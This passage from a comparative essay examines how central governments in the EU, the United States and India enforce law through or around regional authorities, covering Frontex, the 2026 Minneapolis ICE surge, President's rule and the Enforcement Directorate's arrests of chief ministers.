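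Cases recovered only partly after EU Pilot became optional in 2016, which suggests that early settlement does not fully explain the decline. Kelemen and Pavone find no sign that the Commission was dropping weak or minor cases to concentrate on better ones. It won about 90 per cent of its cases both before and after 2004, and the Court, which usually assigns important cases to larger panels of judges, did not do so with the later ones.

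Their evidence on motives is less certain. It comes from 24 anonymous interviews, 17 of them with Commission insiders, and some of those officials may have resented losing control of their cases. Early settlement probably accounts for part of the decline, but it cannot explain much of the Commission's caution towards Hungary and Poland, whose breaches were deliberate. Scheppele (2023), in *Treaties Without a Guardian*, calls the Commission's record on the rule of law over two decades "spotty at best".

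The Commission still faces this pressure when it withholds funds. In December 2023 it released about €10 billion to Hungary the day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had met its conditions on judicial independence, but the European Parliament sued over the decision.

If Kelemen and Pavone are right, the governments restrained the Commission through their votes and their influence over new laws. They would have both even if the Union had its own officials in every town. The decline in the Commission's enforcement is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that governments can restrain the Union because it depends on their administrations.

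### Border guards

The Union's largest uniformed force belongs to Frontex, its border agency. Member states founded the agency in 2004 to coordinate their border guards, and a 2019 law gave it a standing corps of armed officers. *Frontex takes command* (2026), an article on the agency's expansion, puts the corps at about 7,000 officers at the start of that year. The corps should reach 10,000 in 2027, including 3,000 whom Frontex employs directly.

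On 27 October 2026 the Commission proposed enlarging Frontex's corps to 30,000 officers. Most of them would still work for the member states, according to the Commission's press release in Europalov's *(Forslag) Europaparlaments- og rådsforordning (EU) .../... om Den europeiske grense- og kystvakt* (2026). Frontex would double its own staff to about 6,000, and the member states would keep lending it 7,000. The other 17,000 would form a reserve of national border guards who would stay in their normal jobs until Frontex needed them. For comparison, the member states have about 1.5 million police officers.

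Frontex officers normally work under the orders of the country that hosts them. The proposed quick reaction force, which could deploy within 24 hours, would go only where a government asked for it. But *Frontex takes command* explains that under existing law, if a member ignores serious weaknesses at its border, the other governments can adopt binding measures requiring it to accept the Frontex corps. If it still refuses, they can bring back checks on their own borders with it. They have not used this power.

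Frontex helped return 63,493 people from the Union in 2025, more than a third of them by force, but national authorities decided who had to leave. The agency could play a larger part in returns if the Parliament and the governments approve the October proposal. The Brussels Times' *EU border control* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to raise Frontex's budget from almost €6 billion to €11.8 billion for 2028 to 2034. In 2021, the Union's auditors doubted that the agency could manage its previous expansion. According to Statewatch's *Frontex mandate review 2026*, the Commission's own review in 2023 found no immediate need to revise the law. The migration commissioner says the member states asked for the larger force, which suggests that they do not see it as a threat to their authority.

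### Prosecutors

The European Public Prosecutor's Office, which began work in June 2021, investigates fraud and corruption involving the Union's budget. Its prosecutors can open cases and bring charges even if national ministers object. It was handling more than 3,600 cases at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Hungary approved to join European Public Prosecutor's Office* (2026).

The European Public Prosecutor's Office still works mostly through national institutions. Its prosecutors in each country come from that country's legal system, national police make the arrests, and national judges try the cases. EU countries can choose whether to join. Hungary stayed out under Orbán, so for years the office could not prosecute in one of the countries where the Commission was most worried about corruption. Magyar applied in May 2026, and the Commission approved Hungary as the 25th member in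 July, leaving only Denmark and Ireland outside. Once the Hungarian authorities have nominated prosecutors and supplied staff, the office will be able to investigate crimes committed there since June 2021.

### Enforcement against companies

The Union has gone furthest in replacing national enforcement where it deals with large companies.

| Enforcer | What it can do without a member's consent | What it leaves to members | Position in late 2026 |
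|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, on competition | Inspect offices, ban practices, fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Many smaller cases, and help when a company resists an inspection | Decades of experience; fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 |
| Commission, on digital platforms | Demand data, order changes, fine companies up to 6% or 10% of turnover, depending on the law | Most supervision of platforms with fewer than 45 million users in the Union | Fined Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million and X €120 million in 2025 |
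| AI Office, part of the Commission | Test general-purpose AI models and demand documents; the Commission can restrict models and fine companies up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Most other uses of AI | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| Anti-Money Laundering Authority, in Frankfurt | Inspect and fine up to 40 high-risk financial groups | All other firms, and some of the staff on its inspection teams | Opened in July 2025; direct supervision begins in 2028 |

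The Commission can enforce competition law against a company even when the host government sides with the company. In 2016 it ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. Ireland feared losing foreign investment, so it joined Apple in challenging the order. The Court of Justice ruled for the Commission in September 2024, and the Irish government then collected the money.

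A few hundred officials can do this work because the companies are few, keep detailed records and have too much business in Europe to leave. The largest platforms also pay the Commission a fee for supervising them. None of this would help the Union find a person in Naples who has overstayed a visa, or make a Hungarian police officer register an asylum claim.

### Shared databases and automated borders

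The Union's databases make such people easier to find, but national police still have to act on the information. The Schengen Information System holds roughly 90 million alerts, including alerts on wanted or missing people and stolen documents and vehicles. National authorities enter almost all of them, and an officer in any participating country can see them within minutes.

The Entry/Exit System, fully in operation since April 2026, records the fingerprints and faces of short-stay visitors from outside the Union. It automatically identifies visitors who have overstayed, which border guards used to do by reading passport stamps. A separate system, due to start in late 2026, will screen travellers who need no visa and approve most applications without human involvement. Frontex staff will check the doubtful ones, and if doubts remain, a national office will decide. *Frontex takes command*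 also describes a common identity repository that combines data from several biometric databases, so that officers can check a person against all of them at once.

These systems also make it easier to see how well each member guards its border. If one country's guards record far fewer entries than its neighbours' records imply, the Commission can ask why. The October proposal would also require members to report significant events at their borders within 24 hours. A companion law would put return cases into a common digital system, making it harder for a government to ignore return orders unnoticed, although it could still openly refuse to carry them out.

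### What dependence allowed in Hungary and Poland

Because the Union relies on national courts and prosecutors, a government that controls them can weaken Union law. In 2019 a Budapest judge, Csaba Vasvári, asked the Court of Justice whether Hungary's system for appointing court presidents threatened judges' independence. Hungary's supreme court declared his question unlawful, and the president of his court began disciplinary proceedings against him, though he later withdrew them. The Court of Justice ruled in 2021, more than two years after Vasvári asked, that national judges must be free to ask such questions. Other judges had meanwhile seen that asking could lead to disciplinary proceedings.

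The treaty's strongest sanction is to suspend a member's votes. The other governments must first agree unanimously that the member has seriously and persistently violated the Union's values, and for years Poland and Hungary each promised to block such a finding against the other. A requirement of joint consent could protect a German Land from an abusive centre, but in the Union it protected two governments that were weakening checks on their own power.

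The Union's dependence on its members protects their authority. No member has had to fear a Union army or police force, and Britain left in 2020 without armed conflict. But like the Swiss cantons, the members have agreed to transfer much lawmaking to the centre while keeping almost all the force and administration.

The Union's dependence on national enforcement primarily protects the government of each member country, which may use that protection against its own judges, journalists or opposition. A stronger Union police force might have defended some of these people, but the members would also have had good reason to fear it. The Union has instead extended its reach mainly through money and narrow powers such as those of the Prosecutor's Office. Once the office begins work in Hungary, it will be able to prosecute officials there who steal Union funds, but Hungarian prosecutors will normally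 handle thefts from Hungary's own budget.

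## When the centre sends its own officers: immigration enforcement in the United States

The United States government, unlike the European Union, has police officers of its own, and in 2025 and 2026 it sent thousands of them into cities whose police refused to help with deportations. These operations give some idea of the burdens of bypassing local police with people rather than machines.

### Why states handle most crime

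According to Blondel's *The Structure of Criminal Federalism* (2023), the United States had more than 800,000 state and local police officers in 2008, compared with 12,760 FBI agents. Federal prosecutors bring fewer than 5 per cent of the country's felony cases. Their share has stayed at roughly 2 to 5 per cent for a century, apart from a brief rise during Prohibition, even though federal criminal law now covers much of the same conduct as state law.

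Blondel's explanation is that the states have to answer emergency calls, so they need patrols, jails and courts everywhere, while the federal government can pick its cases and borrow what else it needs from them. For example, after Dylann Roof murdered nine people at a Black church in South Carolina in 2015, federal agents joined the manhunt, but patrol officers in a small North Carolina city caught him at a traffic stop. The FBI questioned him at the local police station, and he stayed in state custody until after his federal trial. Blondel thinks that building a second system to match the states' would be "pointless, inefficient, and politically stupid".

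Her explanation works best when both governments want the same person arrested. In immigration they often don't. The Supreme Court ruled in *Arizona v. United States* (2012) that states may not run their own immigration policy. If a state declines to help, federal officers have to enforce immigration law themselves.

### What local police contribute to deportations

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people, finds many of them in local jails. When police book someone for any offence, the jail sends the person's fingerprints to the FBI, which passes them to immigration officials. If ICE wants the person, it asks the jail to hold them for up to 48 hours after they would otherwise be released. A couple of officers can then collect someone who is unarmed and already in a cell.

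Cities and states with "sanctuary" policies, which limit help to ICE, usually refuse such requests and withhold custody of the person unless a judge has signed a warrant. They withhold little information, however, because they still send the fingerprints to get the FBI records their own police need.

ICE then has to find the person at home, at work or in the street. It prefers places where people have already been screened for weapons. In its suit against a New Jersey order, the federal government argued that courthouse arrests are safer because guards screen everyone who enters, according to the court's *Opinion in US v. New Jersey EO* (2026). The government also said it used state property to process and transfer detainees.

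Some states go further and lend ICE their officers. Section 287(g) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, added in 1996, lets ICE train and supervise state and local officers who agree to do immigration work. Most of them used to work only inside jails, where they questioned inmates about their immigration status or served ICE's warrants. In 2025 the Trump administration revived a version, dropped by the Obama administration, that also lets officers question and arrest people while on ordinary patrol.

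Federal arrest records from 2025 suggest that help from local jails matters a lot. Texas and California each have roughly 15 per cent of the country's unauthorised immigrants. In the first half of the year Texas, where jails cooperate, had nearly a quarter of ICE's arrests, while California, which restricts cooperation, had about 7 per cent. Part of this gap may come from where ICE stations its officers. CNN's analysis of the records found that 59 per cent of arrests in states Trump had won took place in jails and prisons, compared with 30 per cent in states he had lost.

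### The expansion of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Congress gave ICE about $75 billion to spend over four years, on top of its annual budget of around $10 billion. By January 2026 the government said the agency had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000. The number of 287(g) agreements rose faster, from 135 to more than 1,300 in a year. Florida and Texas passed laws requiring county sheriffs to sign them. The anti-commandeering rule does not prevent this, because it does not limit what a state can demand of its own counties.

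Where states refused to help, the administration sent federal agents and troops. In Los Angeles in June 2025, Trump deployed the National Guard and 700 Marines to support immigration raids. In Chicago, Border Patrol agents joined ICE in September. An ICE agent shot and killed a man there in the first week of the operation. With several hundred extra agents, the two agencies had made about 4,000 arrests in the area by the end of the year.

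The largest operation, which the government called Metro Surge, began in Minneapolis and St Paul in early December. ICE normally has 80 officers in the two cities, according to court filings reported by the Sahan Journal (2026). FOX 9's *Operation Metro Surge*, citing another court document, reported about 3,000 federal officers in Minnesota at the operation's height. That was around five times the size of the Minneapolis police force. The Sahan Journal puts the peak at more than 4,000, but that seems to include everyone who served at any time. ICE's regional director told the court that federal agents had made about 4,000 arrests with no help from state or local police.

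### Two killings and a blocked investigation

On 7 January 2026 the ICE agent Jonathan Ross shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old American, in her car. Federal officials said she had tried to run agents down. MPR News' *Renee Good's family files civil lawsuits against U.S., federal agents* (2026) reports that bystander video contradicted this, and that witnesses heard agents give her conflicting orders about whether to stay or go. On 24 January federal agents killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old nurse. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE and the Border Patrol, said he was armed and that an agent fired in defence during a struggle. Video and witness accounts conflicted with that statement too.

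Minnesota's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, the state's detective force, would normally have helped investigate both deaths. According to the Hennepin County Attorney's Office (*Hennepin County Attorney’s Office, State of Minnesota, Bureau of Criminal Apprehension sue*, 2026), the FBI agreed to a joint investigation on the day Good died, but the federal government cancelled it within hours, while state detectives were waiting to interview the agents. The office also says that after Pretti's death, federal agents physically kept the detectives away from the scene.

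A third shooting shows why an independent investigation mattered. On 14 January an ICE agent shot Julio Sosa-Celis in the leg, and federal prosecutors charged him with attacking the agent. They dropped the case in February, citing new evidence, and ICE's acting director said two agents had lied under oath.

The state and county sued for the evidence in March. They received most of it only in July, according to ABC News' *Minnesota prosecutors obtain long withheld evidence in protest shooting deaths* (2026). By then the county had charged two ICE agents, one with pointing his gun at people in a car and the other, Christian Castro, with assault in the Sosa-Celis shooting. ICE called the charges against Castro "unlawful" and "a political stunt", according to 560 The Answer's *Minnesota county charges an ICE officer in a nonfatal shooting*. Federal prosecutors brought their own case against an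 agent in September. KROC News reported that one of the prosecutors had told the victims' lawyers that his superiors blocked a more serious civil rights charge. A person familiar with the case disputed this, and the prosecutor lost his job that week.

Blume (2026), in *Minneapolis ICE shootings*, found that the criminal investigations were still far from over on 1 October, when Good's family filed two civil suits. Even if the county charges the agents who killed Good and Pretti, the agents can ask a federal court to hear the case and can claim immunity if they reasonably believed their duties required them to shoot.

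### Minnesota's case against the surge

Minnesota and the two cities asked a federal judge, Katherine Menendez, to end the operation. They argued that it commandeered their resources and was meant to coerce them into changing their policies. Parloff (2026) describes the 26 January hearing in *Minnesota v. Noem*. The state relied heavily on a letter in which Attorney General Pam Bondi made three demands, including the repeal of sanctuary policies, and its lawyers called the letter a ransom note. The government's lawyer replied that places which refuse to cooperate need more federal officers, so the surge only made up for the missing help. Menendez asked why so much of the enforcement had nothing to do with access to jails.

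She nevertheless refused to stop the surge. Axios' *Minnesota ICE surge upheld as judge finds 'balance of harms' lacking* (2026) quotes her as finding evidence of "racial profiling, excessive use of force, and other harmful actions", but not enough to justify an injunction. According to *ICE and the Tenth Amendment*, she saw no way to determine how many federal officers would be too many. The anti-commandeering rule allowed Minnesota to withhold its own police from the operation but gave it no clear right to exclude federal police from Minneapolis.

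Legal commentators disagreed about the ruling. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited as evidence of coercion an offer by Tom Homan, the president's "border czar", to scale back the crackdown in return for access to jails. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) supported congressional scrutiny of the operation but denied that the operation commandeered anyone. Minnesota had more success against a more direct form of pressure in June, when a court struck down federal subpoenas of Minnesota officials and called it "blatantly unlawful and unethical" to open a criminal investigation in order to coerce political opponents, according to another post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

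On 12 February, when about 2,000 agents remained, Homan announced the end of the operation. He called it a success, citing the arrests and better local cooperation. Axios' *ICE surge in Minnesota is over, border czar Homan says* (2026) described the operation as "politically toxic for the White House". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called the announcement a significant retreat and noted a poll in which most adults said Trump's immigration policies had gone too far. Neither the state nor Minneapolis had repealed its sanctuary policies.

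### Exposing an abuse or obstructing the law

Critics of the surge think the state slowed and exposed an abuse of federal power. Marquette Law School's *Federalism by Extortion Comes to Minneapolis* (2026) sets out the view that the administration used the agents to punish voters for their leaders' policies. Local police gave no help, so the agents had to make most of their arrests in public, where residents could film them. The county could charge agents before any federal prosecutor did because it had its own prosecutors. But residents with phones probably did more than state detectives to expose the killings, since the detectives had to wait half a year for the evidence.

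Supporters of the surge see a state obstructing valid national law. *Biden-Nominated Federal Judge Laughs Minnesota’s Neo-Confederate Lawsuit Out of Court*, published by the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that wants less immigration, quotes the government's warning that Minnesota was seeking "veto power over federal immigration enforcement". Congress had passed the immigration laws, and voters had elected a president who promised mass deportations. And when a jail releases someone ICE wants, ICE has to make the arrest on a street or at a doorstep, where it is more dangerous for everybody. This argument has some force against county jails, but less against the state government, whose prisons hand people over to ICE.

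At the hearing, Menendez brought up the civil rights era, when the federal government took strong action against states that resisted its policies. The state's lawyer answered that those interventions had followed the law. The states' conduct also differed, since the governor of Arkansas used soldiers in 1957 to defy a federal court, whereas Minnesota withheld help that it had no duty to give and accepted the ruling when it lost. But a refusal to help can also shield abuses, as it shielded the Ku Klux Klan in the 1870s. In Minneapolis, the evidence of profiling and false testimony makes the critics' view of the agents' behaviour more convincing, but it doesn't settle whether the city should help with lawful deportations.

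### Punishing states without sending police

The federal government can also put pressure on a state without sending anyone. *Agonistic Federalism*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes a new kind of conflict in which the federal government and the states fight over who gets to decide, and the federal government disregards custom and often law. The article says this began in January 2025 and that states had not yet responded with lawless measures of their own, though they might.

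The administration pressures states mainly by withholding money. In April 2025 the Department of Agriculture paused grants to Maine because the state let transgender athletes compete in girls' sports. During the government shutdown that October, the administration froze or cancelled $27.2 billion meant for Democratic-leaning states and $739 million meant for Republican-leaning ones. Courts blocked many such measures, but according to the article, these losses did little to change the administration's strategy.

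The administration also threatened to prosecute officials who obstructed its immigration policy. In 2025 federal agents arrested Hannah Dugan, a Wisconsin judge, and a jury later convicted her of obstructing immigration officers. Prosecutors indicted Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had sued Trump over his business dealings, but a judge dismissed the case.

The article counts cuts to federal services, such as weather forecasting and disaster relief, as another way of attacking states, but concedes that they are a borderline case. The cuts are hard to see as punishment because they also hurt Kentucky and Texas, which had voted for Trump.

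The federal government needs hardly any officers to withhold grants, so a large police force does little to protect a state from losing them. But withholding grants leads to deportations only if the state gives in and cooperates.

### The cost of replacing local police

If Metro Surge had an average of 2,000 agents over ten weeks, which is a rough guess, each arrest took about five weeks of one officer's time. A similar estimate for Chicago is perhaps two weeks, so the Minneapolis figure may be unusually high. But two officers can collect someone from a jail in less than a day, so the lack of local help still seems to have made each arrest take many times more officer time.

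Keeping agents nationwide at the Twin Cities ratio of 3,000 for about 3.7 million people would take around 275,000 officers, more than twelve times as many as ICE has. But the government needs them only where local police refuse to help. About a third of Americans live in states with sanctuary policies, so 90,000 officers might be enough. At an assumed $200,000 a year each for pay, travel and support, they would cost $18 billion a year, roughly what the 2025 law already gives ICE in an average year. The government would also need far more detention space and judges, since the Twin Cities surge alone produced hundreds of petitions from people challenging their detention.

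The federal government could therefore afford to enforce immigration law without local police, as it could have enforced Prohibition. The public's reaction is a bigger obstacle. The City of Minneapolis' *Community impacts from Operation Metro Surge* estimates that businesses lost $445 million in revenue and workers lost $153 million in wages. The city was suing the government and had reason to estimate high, but losses near that scale in dozens of cities would be hard for a president to defend.

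These figures cover only immigration arrests. Blondel estimates that matching everything the states do in criminal justice would take hundreds of thousands of new staff and hundreds of new buildings. The agents in Minneapolis did not take over any of the city's ordinary policing. According to the state's lawyers, they added to it by creating emergencies that local police had to handle.

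## Central forces and investigators in India's states

India's central government has far more police than the US federal government does. The constitution leaves police and public order to the states, whose forces employ about 2.1 million people, but the centre also has roughly a million armed police. The largest central force, the Central Reserve Police Force (CRPF), has more than 300,000 members and deals mainly with riots and insurgencies. The Border Security Force (BSF) has about 265,000, and other forces guard airports, factories and the Himalayan frontier. A 1976 constitutional amendment confirmed that the centre may send these forces into any state to help the civil authorities.

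The centre also influences the officers who run the states' own police. Members of the Indian Police Service pass a national examination, and the centre assigns each of them to a state. The state government decides their postings, but only the centre can dismiss them. Madison, by contrast, had counted on militia officers whom the states appointed.

### Dismissing state governments under Article 356

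Article 356 of the constitution lets the centre take over a state if it is satisfied that the state cannot be governed constitutionally. The central cabinet decides, usually after a report from the state's governor, a largely ceremonial figure whom the centre appoints. The takeover, known as President's rule, lapses after two months unless parliament approves it, and parliament can extend it to as long as three years (Sharma 2024, *Modi's Nehru Jacket*). During President's rule, the state's police and officials work for the centre, as Prussia's did after July 1932.

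In 1959 Jawaharlal Nehru's government used Article 356 to dismiss Kerala's Communist government, which still had a majority in the state assembly. In 1977 a new central government dismissed nine states' Congress governments, and when Congress returned to power in 1980 it dismissed nine run by its opponents. Newslaundry's *How many times has President's Rule been imposed in India?* (2016) counts 63 takeovers between 1971 and 1990, more than half of the 115 up to March 2016. Not all were dismissals, because some state governments had already resigned or lost their majority.

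In 1994 the Supreme Court made it harder for the centre to dismiss a state government, in a case that began in Karnataka. In April 1989 the state's governor received letters from 20 legislators withdrawing their support from the chief minister, S. R. Bommai. Seven soon wrote again to say they had been misled into signing. Bommai offered to prove his majority in an assembly vote, but the centre dismissed him without one.

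In *S.R. Bommai and Ors. v. Union of India and Ors* (1994), the Supreme Court of India ruled that courts may review a takeover. The centre must have objective evidence that constitutional government in the state has become impossible, and a different party's victory in national elections is not enough. If a chief minister's majority is in doubt, the assembly should normally settle it by a vote. The court also barred the centre from dissolving an assembly before parliament has approved the takeover. It found three of the six takeovers before it unlawful. It upheld the other three, which had removed governments of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) after a mob destroyed a mosque at Ayodhya in 1992, because it considered secularism a basic part of the constitution.

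Takeovers then became less common. *President's Rule in Manipur 2025, Key Provisions, History & Legal Aspects*, a guide by the exam-coaching company Vajiram & Ravi, counts 100 between 1950 and 1994, about 2.3 a year, and 30 in the next thirty years, one a year. Totals range from 121 in Sharma, which covers the period up to 2024, to 135 in The Sangai Express' *This is the 11th time that Manipur has come under PR* (2025), probably because some counts include territories that the centre governs more directly. But Newslaundry shows a similar decline, with 27 takeovers from 1991 to 2010.

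Coalition politics may explain as much of the decline as the court does. From 1989 to 2014 no party had a majority in the lower house of parliament, so central governments needed the support of regional parties, which did not want their own state governments taken over. The political scientist Anoop Sadanandan, quoted in The Hindu (2016), calls these parties "effective barriers against central dominance". The next decade helps separate the two explanations, because the BJP under Narendra Modi had its own majority. Sharma counts eight takeovers under Modi up to 2024, although Modi's predecessor had ordered one of them, in Andhra Pradesh. The rate therefore stayed low after the coalitions ended, which suggests that the court's ruling mattered. *An Analysis of Article 356 in Coalition Era of Indian Politics* (2024) likewise predicted that the restraint would survive the BJP's dominance. But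 the BJP had also found other ways to pressure state governments.

The courts have sometimes acted too late. In 2005 the centre dissolved Bihar's assembly before its first meeting. The Supreme Court of India found the dissolution unconstitutional but let the new election go ahead. In 2016 it restored the Congress government of Arunachal Pradesh, the first time it had reinstated a dismissed state government. The chief minister resigned within days, and by the end of the year most of his party's legislators had joined the BJP.

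Sharma thinks judicial protection has since weakened. One of the examples, Uttarakhand in 2016, is poor evidence for this. The Supreme Court suspended an order restoring the chief minister there, but it then ordered a vote in the assembly, which he won. Jammu and Kashmir is much stronger evidence. In 2019, while the state was under President's rule, parliament used the powers of the state's dissolved assembly to end its special autonomy and split it into two territories. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the end of the autonomy and declined to rule on the imposition of President's rule. The state's large police force had not protected it, and now answers to the centre.

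The centre was slower to take over a state run by its own party. Ethnic violence that began in Manipur in May 2023 killed more than 250 people, but the centre did not take over the state until February 2025, after the BJP chief minister had resigned.

### Investigators and border guards

The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), which handles major corruption cases, needs a state's consent to investigate there. Most states used to give it in advance for all cases. By the end of 2024, at least eight states, most of them run by Modi's opponents, had withdrawn this general consent, so the CBI had to ask them case by case. This goes further than American cities' refusal to help immigration officers, because it also keeps the central officers out. However, under a 2010 ruling, the Supreme Court and the states' high courts can order a CBI investigation without the state's consent.

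The Enforcement Directorate (ED), which investigates money laundering, does not need the state's consent. Its officers can search premises, freeze property and make arrests. A judge may normally grant bail only after finding reasonable grounds to believe that the accused is not guilty, so suspects can spend many months in jail before a trial. But money laundering means handling the proceeds of some other crime, and another agency, often the state police, must usually have registered that crime before the ED can act.

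In October 2021 the central government widened the zone in which the Border Security Force (BSF) may search and arrest people in Punjab, West Bengal and Assam, from 15 to 50 kilometres inside the border. The zone now covers about half of Punjab, whose government challenged the change in the Supreme Court. The BSF must still hand suspects to the state police, who investigate.

Central forces also help to police state elections at the request of the Election Commission, an independent national body that can transfer a state's police chiefs during the campaign. In West Bengal's 2021 election, the Commission used about 1,000 companies of up to 100 officers each. Central officers at one polling station shot four people dead and said a crowd had attacked them.

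### The arrests of Soren and Kejriwal

On 31 January 2024 the Enforcement Directorate (ED) arrested Hemant Soren, the chief minister of Jharkhand, over an alleged land fraud. He resigned just before the arrest, and a party colleague took over. On 21 March, weeks before a national election, the ED arrested Arvind Kejriwal, the chief minister of Delhi, over alleged bribes from liquor dealers. Kejriwal refused to resign and tried to govern from jail.

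Soren's government in Jharkhand commanded tens of thousands of police, while Kejriwal's in Delhi commanded none because the city's police report to the central home ministry. This difference did not affect the arrests. Jharkhand's police opened a case against Enforcement Directorate officers after Soren complained about them, but did not try to stop the officers from taking him away.

A state with a large police force can therefore still be vulnerable if the centre can arrest its leaders. The Enforcement Directorate (ED) had only about 2,000 posts nationwide in 2023, roughly one for every thousand state police. That would be far too few to govern Jharkhand, but a few officers are enough to arrest a chief minister, and a judge can keep him in custody by refusing bail. State police can't lawfully block an arrest, and a chief minister who ordered them to would give the centre a good reason to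 impose President's rule under Article 356.

The Jharkhand High Court granted Soren bail after 149 days in custody, finding reason to believe that he was not guilty. He returned as chief minister within a week and won the state election that November, so his government survived the arrest. The CBI arrested Kejriwal while he was still in custody in the ED's case. When the Supreme Court released him in September 2024, one of the two judges considered the CBI's arrest lawful, while the other questioned its timing and necessity. Kejriwal then resigned, and his party lost Delhi's election in February 2025. A year later a trial court threw out the CBI's case against him before trial, and the CBI appealed.

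The Indian Express found in 2022 that 115 of the 121 prominent politicians whom the ED had pursued since 2014 (95 per cent) belonged to the opposition, compared with 54 per cent under the previous government. The imbalance alone doesn't prove bias, since opposition parties ran many states and had contracts and licences to give out. The newspaper's 2024 follow-up is harder to explain without bias. It found 25 opposition politicians under investigation who had joined the BJP or its allies, and investigators had since closed 23 of the cases or let them stall.

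Few of the cases have ended in a conviction. The government told parliament in March 2025 that the ED had opened 193 cases against politicians in ten years and won convictions in two. The ED points out that it wins more than 90 per cent of the trials that reach a verdict, but most of its cases are far from a verdict.

### The bill to remove jailed ministers

In August 2025 the home minister, Amit Shah, introduced a constitutional amendment that would remove ministers from office if they spent thirty days in a row in custody on charges with a maximum sentence of five years or more. It would apply to the prime minister, chief ministers and other ministers. Those who did not resign would lose office automatically on the 31st day, whether or not a trial had begun. Kejriwal's first spell in jail lasted 50 days, longer than the proposed limit.

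Shah's party, the BJP, presents the bill as a measure against corruption, while the opposition calls it a tool for destabilising the governments it runs. The Pioneer's *Panel reworks Bill to remove Chief Ministers* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee had drafted a milder version, which would suspend ministers instead of removing them. The suspension would end if a court acquitted the minister or the prosecution did not proceed within a set time. But on 17 July 2026 the committee, which most opposition parties had boycotted, stopped partway through voting on its report and postponed adopting it. Some BJP members had voted against parts of the draft, according to The Pioneer's *CM removal Bill hits a pause* (2026).

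Parliament then gave the committee until the last week of its winter session, which usually ends just before Christmas (Mishra, 2026, *JPC examining bill to remove PM, CMs gets extension*). Congress argues that the BJP lacks the two-thirds majority needed to pass the amendment (Ranjan, 2026, *Congress says it will fight proposed constitutional amendment on removal of CMs*).

The prime minister would have less to fear from the amendment than a chief minister would, because the CBI and the ED answer to his government. But state police could in principle use the amendment against central ministers. In August 2021 Maharashtra's police arrested Narayan Rane, a member of Modi's cabinet, for saying he would have slapped the state's chief minister. A magistrate released him the same night.

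### West Bengal and the case for central force

Modi's government argues that it needs central investigators because state police protect corrupt or violent politicians. Several cases in West Bengal under Mamata Banerjee, its chief minister from 2011, support this argument. In 2019 Kolkata's police briefly detained CBI officers who had come to question the city's police commissioner, Rajeev Kumar. After the state election of 2021, the Calcutta High Court ordered the CBI to investigate murders and rapes that the state police had mishandled. In January 2024 a crowd attacked ED officers who had come to search the home of a local leader of Banerjee's party, the Trinamool Congress. The state police took 55 days to arrest the leader. The High Court found them biased and gave the case to the CBI.

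On 8 January 2026 Banerjee intervened in person while the ED was searching the Kolkata office of I-PAC, her party's political consultants, in a coal-smuggling case. The ED claims that she and senior police officers, including Kumar, by then head of the state's police, barged in and removed evidence (Choudhury, *Supreme Court reserves verdict on ED's Article 32 plea for CBI probe*). Banerjee maintained that the material belonged to her party. The ED went first to the High Court, where uproar in the courtroom prevented a hearing, and then to the Supreme Court. The state objected that the procedure the ED was using exists to protect citizens from governments. In August the judges said they intended to transfer the investigation (Bakshi, 2026, *Supreme Court Mulls CBI Probe Against Mamata Banerjee Over Alleged Obstruction*). They heard the final arguments on 29 October and reserved their verdict.

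The centre also has a strong case on insurgency. The CRPF and state police have fought Maoist rebels together in central India, and annual deaths of civilians and security personnel in that conflict fell by about 85 per cent between 2010 and 2024. Few of the affected states could have paid for such a campaign alone.

The opposition replies that the investigators choose their targets to suit the BJP, and some judges have shared its concern. In May 2025 the Supreme Court suspended an ED investigation of Tamil Nadu's state-owned liquor company, and the chief justice said the agency was "crossing all limits" and violating the federal structure.

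State governments use their own police in much the same way. In 2023 Andhra Pradesh's police arrested the state's opposition leader, N. Chandrababu Naidu, who spent 52 days in jail and won the next election. In May 2022 Punjab's police arrested a BJP spokesman at his home in Delhi for threatening Kejriwal, whose party ran Punjab. Police in BJP-run Haryana stopped the Punjab officers' cars on the way back, and Delhi's police, who report to the central government, took the spokesman home.

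States have also arrested central investigators. In December 2023, Tamil Nadu's anti-corruption police arrested an ED officer whom they had allegedly caught with a bribe. Neither government trusted the other to investigate the case, and in August 2026 the Supreme Court proposed transferring it to a central agency (Jain, 2026, *Supreme Court Proposes Transferring Tamil Nadu Bribery Case Against ED Officer*).

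In West Bengal, the conflict between the police and the ED eased after Banerjee's party lost power in 2026. ED officers met the state police to arrange the exchange of case information (IANS's *ED, Bengal Police hold coordination meets for exchange of case-related information*, 2026). A state official told IANS that the previous government had often failed to give the ED details of cases it asked about, including arms smuggling and human trafficking (IANS's *ED starts procuring details of cases in Bengal for possible PMLA probe*, 2026). The official worked for the new government and had reason to blame the old one. But if the official's account is right, withholding files hindered the ED in many cases, while Banerjee's confrontation at I-PAC affected one search and left her facing a possible CBI investigation.

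## Digital identity and direct payments in India

India's states keep police files and the lists of people entitled to welfare, and for decades most central welfare money passed through state offices. Aadhaar, a national identity system that began issuing numbers in 2010, now allows the central government to pay many people directly. Each resident gets a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph, and a bank or welfare office can check a person against the central database in seconds. The authority that runs Aadhaar has issued more than 1.4 billion numbers, though some holders have died.

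Officials use the term direct benefit transfer for welfare that goes straight to the recipient, usually into a bank account. In the year to March 2024 the central government counted about 6.9 trillion rupees (some $83 billion) of these transfers. This total somewhat overstates direct payments, because it includes subsidised food and fertiliser as well as cash.

### One wage payment, before and after

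India's rural employment guarantee, which began in 2006, promised every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. Suppose a woman used it to get work digging a village pond. Her village council registered the household, a local supervisor wrote her attendance on a paper roll, a technician measured the digging, and a state officer approved the pay. The central government funded the wages but sent the money to accounts that state and district officials controlled. A postmaster or village official handed her the cash, usually after recognising her face. Any of these people could invent a worker or keep part of a real worker's wage.

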